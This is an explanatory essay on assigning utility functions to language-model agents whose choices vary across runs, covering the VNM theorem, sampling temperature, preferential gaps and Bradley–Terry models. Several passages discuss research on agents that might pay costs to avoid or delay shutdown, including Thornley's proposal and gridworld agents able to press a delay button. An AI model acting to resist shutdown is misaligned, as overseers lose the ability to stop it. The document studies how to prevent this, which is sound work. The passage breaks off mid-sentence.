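# Assigning a single utility function to an AI agent whose behaviour varies between runs

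## What a utility function requires and why sampled behaviour raises a doubt

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use these functions to describe consumers, and people who work on AI safety use them to describe what an AI system is likely to pursue. The usual justification is the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem, published in the 1940s, which proves that any agent whose preferences meet four conditions has a utility function. The theorem applies to fixed preferences, meaning that the agent ranks one option above another, or ranks them equal, and does not change that ranking.

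Agents built on language models often don't look like that. Suppose an agent that maintains a software project is given a free hour in its prompt for one of two jobs: A, fixing a reported bug, or B, writing some missing tests. An engineer does 100 runs from this prompt, where a run is one execution of a fixed model from a given starting prompt, with its own random draws. The agent picks A in 70 runs and B in 30. Its choice frequency is the share of runs in which it picks A over B in the same context, here 70 per cent. A's lead is unlikely to be luck, since a fair coin lands heads 70 or more times in 100 tosses only about four times in 100,000. What values, then, does the agent's utility function assign to A and B?

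An agent that always acts on a higher utility for A picks A 100 times out of 100. A higher utility for A therefore does not by itself explain why an agent picks A in some runs but not in others.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 90 per cent chance of a working bug fix and a 10 per cent chance of no change. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. Lotteries can also have lotteries as prizes. The lottery pL + (1−p)M yields L with probability p and M otherwise.

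L ≽ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M. If L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not, the agent strictly prefers L to M. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them, written L ~ M. The four axioms are conditions on this relation. The examples add a third job, updating the documentation (C), to the agent's list.

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent ranks the bug fix against the tests or holds them exactly equal; "these two don't compare" is not an option.
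2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. An agent that ranks the bug fix above the tests and the tests above the documentation also ranks the bug fix above the documentation.
3. Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p at which pL + (1−p)N ~ M. Some gamble between the bug fix and the documentation is exactly as good as the tests for certain.
4. Independence: for any lottery N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. An agent that ranks the bug fix above the tests also ranks a coin toss between the bug fix and the documentation above a coin toss between the tests and the documentation.

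Now take a finite set of outcomes o₁ to oₙ and all the lotteries over them. The agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Here EU is expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

This u is the agent's VNM utility function.

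The proof builds the utility function from the agent's indifferences. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any outcome in between and some gamble between the best and the worst. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and the worst, in which the chance of the best equals the lottery's expected utility. Ranking lotteries by expected utility is therefore the same as ranking them by that chance.

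The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Both scales represent the same preferences. In general, a utility function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that if u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

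Changing the utilities in a way that preserves only their order can change which option has the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60 per cent chance of rain. Suppose that getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are ranked the same, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it 4.4. A VNM utility function therefore requires more information than the order in which an agent ranks outcomes.

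The freedom to choose a and b also means that the theorem provides no common scale for comparing two agents' utilities. If one agent assigns an outcome a utility of 5 and another assigns it 3, that doesn't show that the first cares more about it. The same limit would apply to two runs of one model if they had separate utility functions.

### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem establishes that a function exists, but not that the agent computes, stores or consults it. Philosophers disagree about how much its existence shows about the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics object that an agent that can be represented with a utility function need not have one, because the same preferences also fit representations in which the agent does not maximise expected utility.

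Choice frequencies don't appear in the theorem either. Its probabilities are chances within the options, like the 3/4 in the holiday example, and the traveller has a settled judgement about the option containing that chance. The 70 per cent in the software example is how often the agent makes a particular choice. None of the four axioms converts that frequency into a utility of 0.7 or any other number.

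Predicting choices from preferences requires a further assumption, the simplest being that an agent always picks the option it strictly prefers. Under this assumption, if A has the higher utility, the agent will pick it 100 times out of 100. If the two options have equal utility, any split is possible, including 70 to 30, 50 to 50 and 100 to 0. Neither case explains why an agent would consistently pick A 70 times out of 100.

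How demanding completeness is depends on how preference relates to choice. On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, a preference is a disposition to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that completeness then holds automatically, since the agent must pick something. Most philosophers instead treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may lack a judgement about some pairs. The difference matters for language models because experimenters often make them answer "A" or "B". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue that such forced choices mix genuine preferences with artefacts of the questioning method. Across 24 models, they found that stated preferences agreed substantially better with choices made in context when the models could answer neutrally or abstain while stating them, so at least some forced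 answers reflect very little preference.

Steady behaviour is also not enough for a VNM utility function. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Each lottery draws one ticket from 100. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with 33 tickets that pay $2,500, 66 that pay $2,400 and one that pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets at $2,500 to 34 tickets at $2,400 when all the other tickets pay nothing. Removing a $2,400 prize on 66 tickets from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so this combination of preferences violates independence. Someone could make these same two choices every time and still have no VNM utility function, so variation between runs is a separate difficulty.

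### How a language-model agent produces a choice

A language model consists of weights, numbers that training has fixed, and it works on a context: everything it has in view when it chooses, including the instructions, the results of any tools and its own earlier output. One pass through the model turns the context into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

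probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. The token joins the context and the cycle repeats until the output is complete.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible output or action in every context. With the weights and settings fixed, the policy stays the same from run to run, and only the outputs or actions sampled from it differ.

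Suppose the maintenance agent answers with a single token, and at temperature 1 "A" has probability 0.7 and "B" has 0.3. The probability of A rises to about 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token, so the agent picks A every time. The operator can therefore change how often the agent picks A from 60 to 100 per cent without changing the weights or the prompt. Anyone who reports a choice frequency as a fact about a model should also report the temperature.

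Most agents write something before they answer, and a random draw early in that text can determine everything after it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, an experiment on how the setting of a question affects models' preferences, each model had 768 tokens for reasoning before its final answer. If the maintenance agent happens to begin its reasoning with the users whom the bug affects, it may be nearly certain to pick A by the time it answers. If it happens to begin with the risk of future bugs, it may be nearly certain to pick B. A choice that splits 70 to 30 from the starting prompt can therefore come from two different contexts, each with an almost predictable answer.

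### Which differences belong to the same choice

Random sampling is the main reason a model gives different answers to the same prompt, but some variation remains even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. One user's token scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is, which can change the chosen token when two are almost tied.

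The company's engineers asked one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 completions were identical. The change made generation slower; a separate test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. The experiment used one prompt and one model, and both phrases name the same place, so it can't be used to estimate how often rounding would change an agent's actual decision. It does show that numerical nondeterminism can be removed, but not just by setting the temperature to zero.

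Changes in wording or in the order of the options are a separate source of variation, because they give the model a different context. Alonso (2026) put 30 arbitrary word pairs to 42 models, in normal and swapped order, and the models chose the first-listed word in 60.4 per cent of 48,316 answers. This audit is small and self-published, so it is useful mainly as an illustration. Some word preferences were still lopsided after he combined the two orders. For example, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6 per cent of the time. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, five models made over a million pairwise choices, some with no setting and some with an instruction to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. Their preferences among 15 countries shifted systematically with the setting.

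Earlier context can also change which persona a model adopts. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) observe that models reliably pick some tasks over others, yet can adopt personas with radically different preferences. They trained linear probes, simple predictors that read a model's internal activity, to forecast which of two tasks it would pick. The probes identified a direction in that activity that tracks the model's preferences as they shift from prompt to prompt. Something inside a model may well play part of the role of a utility function. This evidence comes from examining the model's internals, though, and the VNM theorem would not have predicted it.

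Only random sampling and numerical nondeterminism can make an agent choose differently in the same context. Changing the wording, the option order or the preceding conversation changes the context, and a policy can assign the options different probabilities in different contexts. But if swapping the order of A and B flips the agent's pick while the bug and the tests stay the same, a utility function defined only on those outcomes cannot explain the flip. This is a separate problem from the 70 to 30 split, and an experimenter who pools answers from several wordings mixes the two. Comparing models from separate training runs would add another difference, since each has its own weights and is, strictly, a different agent.

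### Strong and weak preferences

Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers on the persona study, describes a spectrum from strong to weak preferences. Strong preferences "persist across reasonable variations in context, wording, and framing". Weak preferences are statistical tendencies that appear in an average over many trials and flip when conditions change. Nottingham quotes this distinction in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* as part of her case for describing models by their transition probabilities rather than by utility functions.

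A tendency is strong if it holds when the wording or the order of the options changes, which is different from how often the agent chooses an option. For example, one version of the maintenance agent might pick A 70 per cent of the time in every wording and in either order. Another might pick A every time when A comes first and 40 per cent of the time when A comes second. Both average 70 per cent across the two orders. The first agent's tendency towards A is strong, although it never gives a unanimous answer. The second agent's is weak, although it is unanimous when A comes first. A hundred runs of one prompt measure choice frequency fairly well but provide no information about strength, because the wording never changes.

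The evidence on how common weak preferences are is mixed. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues found that five frontier models had highly consistent preferences across two independent methods of eliciting them. This is compatible with the shifting country rankings, because preferences that agree across two ways of asking can still differ between a news article and a Reddit post, and a model may have some stable preferences and others that change.

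### The decisions, in order

Writing down a utility function for the maintenance agent first requires settling several questions in order, because each answer limits the next.

1. What counts as the same choice? This means fixing the prompt, the order of the options, the temperature and the point in the run at which the choice takes place. Without this, nobody can tell whether 70 to 30 is variation in one choice or an average over several.
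2. What does the variation mean? The agent may hold A and B equal, or have no ranking of them. It may have one fixed utility for each and make random errors, or draw one of several rankings in each run. It may even be following a policy for which choosing at random is best.
3. What has the utility function? It could belong to a single run or to the population of runs, meaning all the runs of the model in a given use, taken together.
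4. How do choices at different times fit together? An agent that picks A now and B an hour later may be inconsistent, or it may care about the whole sequence of events and not only the final result. Whether an agent that nobody can exploit must maximise expected utility also depends on this.

Fitting comes after all four questions have been answered. A fitting program will usually return a number for A and a number for B even if nobody has thought about the questions, so getting numbers doesn't show that the answers were right. Checking them requires testing whether a single ordering can explain the choices and whether the function predicts new ones. Only then is it worth asking whether a safety analysis should model the utility function or instead the policy that produced the 70 and the 30.

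## What it means when the same choice comes out differently

Suppose the engineer has fixed the prompt, the order of the options, the temperature and the point in the run at which the maintenance agent chooses, and the agent still picks the bug fix (A) in 70 runs and the tests (B) in 30. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences* reports that people also often make different choices when they face the same options many times, even in experiments that give them no feedback to learn from.

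An agent that chooses A in some runs and B in others may be indifferent between them, may have no preference between them (not even indifference), or may value A more and make random errors. These explanations lead to different utility functions, or to none. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, develop methods for identifying when random choice comes from indifference, from indecisiveness (a missing preference) or from experimentation (occasionally passing over the best option to try another). Experimentation is unlikely here, because each run starts afresh and can't use what an earlier run learned. An agent might also randomise on purpose because no fixed choice would serve its goals as well.

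### Indifference

Equal utilities are compatible with any split, so something other than the utility function must explain why the split is 70 to 30. The explanation could be as trivial as which job the agent tends to mention first in its reasoning.

Indifference becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of varied choices grows. VNM preferences are transitive, so an agent that is indifferent between A and B, and between B and updating the documentation (C), is also indifferent between A and C. If we read every varied choice as a tie, we may soon have to assign the same utility to most of the agent's options. Suppose the agent varies between A and B and between B and C, but picks A over C in all 100 runs. To treat all three options as tied, we would have to assume that the agent breaks ties in favour of A every time against C but only sometimes against B. It is simpler to conclude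 that at least one of the varied choices was not a tie.

### A missing preference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who works on designing AI agents that don't resist shutdown, defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X when X and Y are the only options. It lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose stochastically, picking X on some occasions and Y on others. The maintenance agent therefore lacks a preference between A and B under this definition. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term and doesn't claim that preference in the ordinary sense is just behaviour.

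Thornley distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between two options. The agent is indifferent if every improvement to one option, however small, makes it prefer that option, and every worsening makes it prefer the other. It has a preferential gap if some improvement or worsening leaves it choosing stochastically. An agent has incomplete preferences if it has a preferential gap between at least one pair of options.

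His example uses three ice cream flavours. On Monday the shop has pistachio and mint, and he chooses stochastically between them. On Tuesday the chocolate chips arrive, and he chooses stochastically between pistachio and mint choc chip. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he deterministically chooses mint choc chip over plain mint.

No single real-valued utility function can represent these preferences. Suppose that u assigns a number to each flavour, and that he prefers one flavour to another exactly when its number is higher. Then:

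- He lacks a preference between pistachio and mint, so u(pistachio) = u(mint).
- He lacks a preference between pistachio and mint choc chip, so u(pistachio) = u(mint choc chip).
- It follows that u(mint) = u(mint choc chip).
- But he prefers mint choc chip to mint, so u(mint choc chip) > u(mint), which is a contradiction.

In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that even without the completeness axiom, under suitable conditions, there is still a function that gives L a higher expected utility than M whenever the agent prefers L to M. But L can also have the higher expected utility when the agent has no preference between them. For example, we could assign 3 to mint, 4 to mint choc chip and either 5 or 1 to pistachio. Both assignments respect Thornley's one preference among the three, for mint choc chip over mint, but each also ranks pistachio against the mint flavours, which Thornley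 does not.

Using a set of utility functions avoids this. The agent prefers L to M if every function in the set gives L the higher expected utility, and it has a preferential gap if some functions favour L and others favour M. One function might be based on richness, with pistachio at 3, mint choc chip at 2 and mint at 1. Another might be based on freshness, with mint choc chip at 3, mint at 2 and pistachio at 1. The agent then prefers mint choc chip to mint, because it scores higher on both functions, and has a preferential gap between pistachio and each of the other two flavours.

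*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) provides axioms for a model like this, in which the agent has a single probability distribution and several utility functions. The paper calls this "indecisiveness in tastes" and distinguishes it from "indecisiveness in beliefs". The maintenance agent would be indecisive in tastes if it had no fixed way to weigh today's users against future bugs, and indecisive in beliefs if it had no settled estimate of how many users the bug affects. Neither explains why the split is 70 to 30 and not 40 to 60. Explaining the ratio would require a further rule, such as drawing one function from the set at the start of each run, which would make the model a mixture of orderings.

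A preferential gap can be small or large. Thornley would still choose stochastically between pistachio and mint if the shop added chocolate chips to the mint, but he would always choose pistachio if it added raisins instead. He proposes AI agents that have a preferential gap between any two histories of different lengths, where the length is the time until shutdown. The gap would remain however much better one of the histories became. This is meant to ensure that the agents won't give anything up to make an early shutdown less likely. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because a slight improvement to the longer history would make the agent prefer it.

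An agent can also lack a preference and still make the same choice every time. Some theorists assume that an agent without a preference keeps to the status quo. Suppose the maintenance agent always takes the first job on the list, A, when it has no preference. It would pick A in all 100 runs, and on Thornley's definition it would prefer A. Danan explains in *Dissertation Abstract* that an individual's choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume that those preferences are complete.

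### Error around a fixed utility

On this reading, the agent has one fixed utility for each option, and a new random error is added to each utility every time the agent chooses. The agent picks the option with the higher total. If option A has a higher utility than option B, the agent usually picks A, but sometimes the errors favour B by enough to reverse the order.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then:

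P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B))/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors.

The Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is:

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended it to menus of any size, where the probability of an option is its exp(u) divided by the sum of exp(u) over the menu. Independent errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give the same formula. The choice between the two models rarely matters in practice, because with σ set to 1.6 their probabilities differ by at most about two percentage points.

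Under Bradley–Terry, a choice frequency of 50 per cent corresponds to a utility gap of 0, 70 per cent to a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and 99 per cent to a gap of about 4.6. Gaps add up, so the formula also predicts choices that nobody has observed. If the agent picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, the gap between A and C is about 1.7, and the agent should pick A over C about 84 per cent of the time.

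Language models fit this description unusually well, at least in theory. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the standard rule for sampling a token is exactly a model with Gumbel errors, in which each token's score is its fixed utility and the temperature is the scale of the error. If the maintenance agent answers with a single token, its 70 per cent at temperature 1 and 84 per cent at temperature 0.5 come from the same utility gap of 0.85, with half as much noise at the lower temperature.

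The proof applies to any scores, including those of a model trained on nonsense, so it can't be evidence that the scores measure how much the model values the outcomes. Each score belongs to a token in a particular context. To reflect a stable utility for the bug fix, the score would also have to respond appropriately when the bug fix itself changes.

### Improving one option slightly

These explanations predict different results when one option gets slightly better. Suppose that, in another version of the example, the agent chooses A in half of its runs and B in the other half. The engineer then adds a small benefit to A, such as correcting a misspelt error message in the same fix. This improved job is A+.

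If the agent is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to A, transitivity implies that it prefers A+ to B. For example, if A and B both have utility 5 and A+ has utility 5.1, an agent that always acts on its strict preferences will choose A+ over B every time.

An agent with a preferential gap between A and B may choose A+ over A every time and still choose stochastically between A+ and B, as Thornley does with mint choc chip and pistachio.

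Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small improvement to A changes how often the agent picks it over B only slightly. If A and B have equal utility and A+ has 0.1 more, the agent picks A+ over B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 52.5 per cent. It picks A+ over A with the same probability, so it also fails to take the obvious improvement nearly half the time.

The engineer can also offer all three jobs at once. An agent with a gap should then pick A+ or B but never A, provided it never takes an option when it prefers another available one. The table shows the predictions.

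| Options offered | Indifference | Preferential gap | Bradley–Terry, gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | any split | any split in which both occur | 50% A |
| A+ or B | A+ every time | may go on varying | 52.5% A+ |
| A+ or A | A+ every time | A+ every time | 52.5% A+ |
| A+, A or B | A+ every time | A+ or B, never A | 35.6% A+, 32.2% A, 32.2% B |

Economists have disagreed about how well choices can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to tell them apart from choices alone. They weaken a standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which the choices in the table's gap column violate. Under that axiom, if the agent would pick either A or B when only those two are available, it can't treat B as acceptable and A as unacceptable on a larger menu. *Eliciting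 and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) is more cautious, noting that it is not obvious how choice data could separate the two once preferences may be incomplete. The table shows one way to do it, but the method works only if the experimenter already knows that A+ is an improvement by the agent's own standards.

The size of the improvement also matters. The engineer would need about 6,300 runs with A and another 6,300 with A+ to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 52.5 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A hundred runs of each would rarely detect it.

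A larger improvement is a better test. Under Bradley–Terry, if the agent picks A and B equally often, it must pick A+ over B exactly as often as it picks A+ over A. Suppose it picks A+ over A in 98 runs out of 100, but A+ over B in only 55. A preferential gap predicts this pattern, but indifference doesn't, and neither does any assignment of utilities with independent errors.

Another possible explanation is that the errors are correlated. A and A+ involve the same bug, so an agent that overestimates the bug's importance in one run will overestimate both options. This shared error cancels when the agent compares A+ with A, so it picks A+ almost every time. The error still affects the comparison between A+ and B, so that choice continues to vary. A mixture of orderings gives the same result if every ordering ranks A+ above A.

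Testing improvements of several sizes can help distinguish errors from a preferential gap. With errors of either kind, the share of runs in which the agent picks A+ over B should rise steadily as A+ gets better. With a preferential gap, the share can stay flat and then jump to 100 per cent once the improvement is large enough, but it can also rise steadily, because the theory doesn't restrict frequencies between 0 and 100 per cent. The gap theory is therefore hard to refute and predicts less than the error model does.

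Describing the improvement also changes the prompt, which can itself affect the choice. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between financial portfolios and found that moving an option to a different position could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse could change the strength of preference between the original two. Effects like these could easily hide a real shift of 2.5 percentage points, so the engineer should also test a change of wording that adds no benefit.

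### Whether a 99 to 1 split shows a preference

Taken literally, Thornley's definition implies that an agent that picks A over B in 99 per cent of runs lacks a preference between them, just as an agent that picks each half the time does. A language model's sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero at any temperature above zero. Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, a model that answers with a single token would therefore have no preferences at temperature 1, even between fixing a bug and deleting the whole project. At temperature 0, the same model would have a preference in nearly every choice.

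Seeing the same choice in every run cannot confirm that an agent chooses deterministically. An agent that picks A with probability 0.97 still has about a 5 per cent chance of picking it in all 100 runs of a test.

An obvious fix, setting a threshold for preference, can make an agent with one fixed utility function look as if it had incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent counts as preferring X to Y only if it picks X at least 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that Bradley–Terry perfectly describes the earlier agent, which picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, and let B+ be a version of the tests worth 3 more units of utility than B. The agent picks B+ over B about 95 per cent of the time and B+ over A about 90 per cent of the time. Under the threshold, it counts as preferring B+ to B but as having no preference between A and either of them, which is the ice-cream pattern.

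A graded measure avoids the sharp line. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. The agents could press a button to delay shutdown, and their "Neutrality" score was highest when they were equally likely to bring about each possible length of game. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probability is spread, is also highest when the outcomes are equally likely. It is 1 bit for a 50 to 50 split, 0.88 bits for 70 to 30 and 0.08 bits for 99 to 1. By this measure the 99 to 1 agent is very close to having a preference, which seems right.

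The literal definition still works as a target for training, where the designer wants one choice to be clearly random and another to be as close to certain as possible, but it poorly describes an agent that somebody else has trained. For such an agent, it is better to report how often it makes each choice, and to treat a 99 to 1 split as a strong tendency towards A with rare exceptions. Those exceptions can still matter, because at that rate the agent picks B about 1,000 times in 100,000 runs.

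### Whether the variation is really error

Calling the 30 runs "errors" assumes that the agent was trying to pick A. The evidence for this is that it usually picks A, so the argument risks being circular. For a single pair of options it is circular, because any frequency strictly between 0 and 100 per cent fits Bradley–Terry with some utility gap, so the fit is no evidence for the model. The frequency also can't separate the gap from the noise. A gap of 0.85 with one unit of noise and a gap of 8.5 with ten units both give 70 per cent.

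Luce derived the formula without assuming that the agent has a hidden true preference or makes errors. He started from a condition on choice probabilities, now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B stays the same whatever else is on the menu. In 1960 the economists H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak studied a more general class of models, in which an agent's utilities are random. Economists now call these random utility models, and *Random Utility*, a chapter of *Stochastic Choice Theory* (Strzalecki, 2025), presents their theory. The random utilities produce a ranking of the options each time the agent chooses. The same choice frequencies can therefore come from one fixed utility function with errors or from tastes that change from one choice to the next.

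Evidence for error has to come from somewhere else. If a diner corrects an order, the correction is a good reason to call the first choice a mistake. The engineer could look for something similar by reading the 30 runs in which the agent picked B. "Error" is a fair description if the agent misread the bug report in most of them or picked A when given a chance to reconsider, but not if it gave sensible reasons for writing tests first and stood by them. This evidence is imperfect because the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its choice, but using it doesn't require assuming the utility function that the engineer is trying to find.

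For a language model, the word "error" also misdescribes the mechanism. When the software samples "B" at a probability of 0.3, it is working as its designers intended. The error model can still be a useful, compact way to predict frequencies, as long as nobody takes "error" to mean that the agent would pick A every time if it were more capable or more careful.

### Whether a utility that predicts frequencies is a VNM utility

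A VNM utility function ranks lotteries by their expected utility, while a Bradley–Terry utility function predicts how often the agent picks each option. The same numbers can serve as both, but fitting them to choices between sure outcomes doesn't show that their expected values match the agent's ranking of lotteries.

Suppose the agent's choice frequencies among the three jobs give utilities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The engineer offers a coin toss that leads to A on heads and C on tails. Its expected utility is 1, the same as B's, so if the fitted numbers are also VNM utilities, the agent should split 50 to 50 between B and the coin toss. If it picks B 60 per cent of the time, Bradley–Terry gives the coin toss a utility of about 0.6 rather than 1. The original numbers still predict every choice among A, B and C, but they aren't the agent's VNM utilities.

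The agent might still have a VNM utility function with different numbers. We can look for one by defining L ≽ M to mean that the agent picks L over M at least half the time, then checking whether this relation satisfies the four axioms. If it does, we can set the utility of C to 0 and the utility of A to 1. B's utility is then the probability p at which the agent is equally likely to pick B or a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. This might be 0.6, even though the choice frequencies put B exactly halfway between A and C. How often an agent picks one option over another need not be proportional to the difference in their VNM utilities.

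The two kinds of utility also differ in whether their scale affects the predictions. Doubling every VNM utility leaves the agent's preferences the same, but doubling every Bradley–Terry utility while keeping the noise fixed changes a 70 to 30 split into 84 to 16.

Buchanan and Foster assume that a model's scores are a positive affine transformation of an underlying utility. They also cite the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, who showed in 2018 that this kind of choice model can fail to identify an agent's attitude to risk. Under one common formula for expected utility, the gap in expected utility between two gambles shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows. The predicted choice then moves back towards 50 to 50, so the same frequency can fit both a moderately cautious and an extremely cautious agent. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by choosing a utility formula in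 which the gap keeps changing in one direction as risk aversion grows.

Their "completeness index" measures the probability that a model answers with one of the listed options rather than some other token, so a model could score almost 100 per cent and still have a preferential gap between every pair of portfolios.

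## When choosing at random is the best policy

The maintenance agent's 70 to 30 split might also come from a policy that serves its goals better than any fixed choice would. For an agent that decides alone and wants only to maximise expected utility, this is impossible, and the proof takes two lines. If the agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise, then:

EU = p·u(A) + (1−p)·u(B)

EU ≤ the larger of u(A) and u(B), because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it

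If A has utility 1 and B has utility 0, an agent that picks A 70% of the time and B otherwise gets 0.7 on average, while an agent that always picks A gets 1. Randomising lowers average utility unless the options are tied. Similarly, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* that an agent that draws a complete plan at random at the start and then follows it can't do better than the best plan it might have drawn.

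The proof works because expected utility is linear in p, so its graph is a straight line, which is highest at one of its ends. If the graph is curved, its highest point can lie between the ends, and then the best policy is random. This can happen when an agent faces the same choice repeatedly without knowing it, when somebody else predicts its policy, or when the objective itself depends on the probabilities.

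### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is about a man driving home from a bar on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he ends up at a motel (payoff 1). He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

He can follow only two deterministic rules. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Neither rule takes him home, because to get home he must continue at one intersection and exit at the next, and the two look the same to him.

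Now suppose that he continues with probability p at each intersection, with a fresh random draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1−p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is:

4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The payoff there is 4/3, compared with 1.25 for a fair coin and 1 for the best deterministic rule.

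The driver has to make a separate random choice at each exit. If he instead rolled a die once in the bar, with a 2/3 chance of committing to always continue and a 1/3 chance of committing to always exit, his average payoff would be only 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein use "absentmindedness" for problems in which an agent can face the same choice twice on one path without being able to tell the two occasions apart. They prove that some deterministic rule is always at least as good as any random one unless the problem involves absentmindedness, in which case there are always some payoffs for which a random rule beats every deterministic one. An agent that forgets a fact but never faces the same choice twice gains nothing by randomising, because its expected payoff is linear in each probability. The driver's formula contains p² only because the same rule operates twice.

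They also argue that the driver would want to revise his plan when he reaches an intersection. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the considerations differ between planning and acting, but that the two are not inconsistent. The calculation above concerns only the plan he makes in the bar.

A language-model agent usually has its earlier output in its context, so it rarely resembles the driver within a single run. It could resemble him if the software cleared the context between steps and presented the same prompt again.

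### Runs that share a payoff

Separate runs of one model are a closer match. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an interpretation from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the "driver" is an organisation whose members have the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation may have to give them all the same simple instructions.

Suppose that the engineer starts two runs of the maintenance agent on the same project, and neither can see what the other does. The project gains 7 if one run fixes the bug (A) and the other writes the tests (B). It gains 4 if both fix the bug, since the second fix adds nothing, and 0 if both write tests, since the bug remains. If each run picks A with probability p, the expected gain is:

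7·2p(1−p) + 4p² = 14p − 10p²

With these payoffs, the best policy is to fix the bug with probability p = 0.7, which gives two runs an expected gain of 4.9. Two runs that always fix the bug gain only 4.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give A a utility 0.85 higher than B. Yet if the other run picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, both jobs are equally good for a single run. Picking A gains 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.9 on average, and picking B gains 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.9. The probabilities still matter, because two runs that each pick A half the time gain only 4.5 on average.

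Randomising helps here only under certain conditions:
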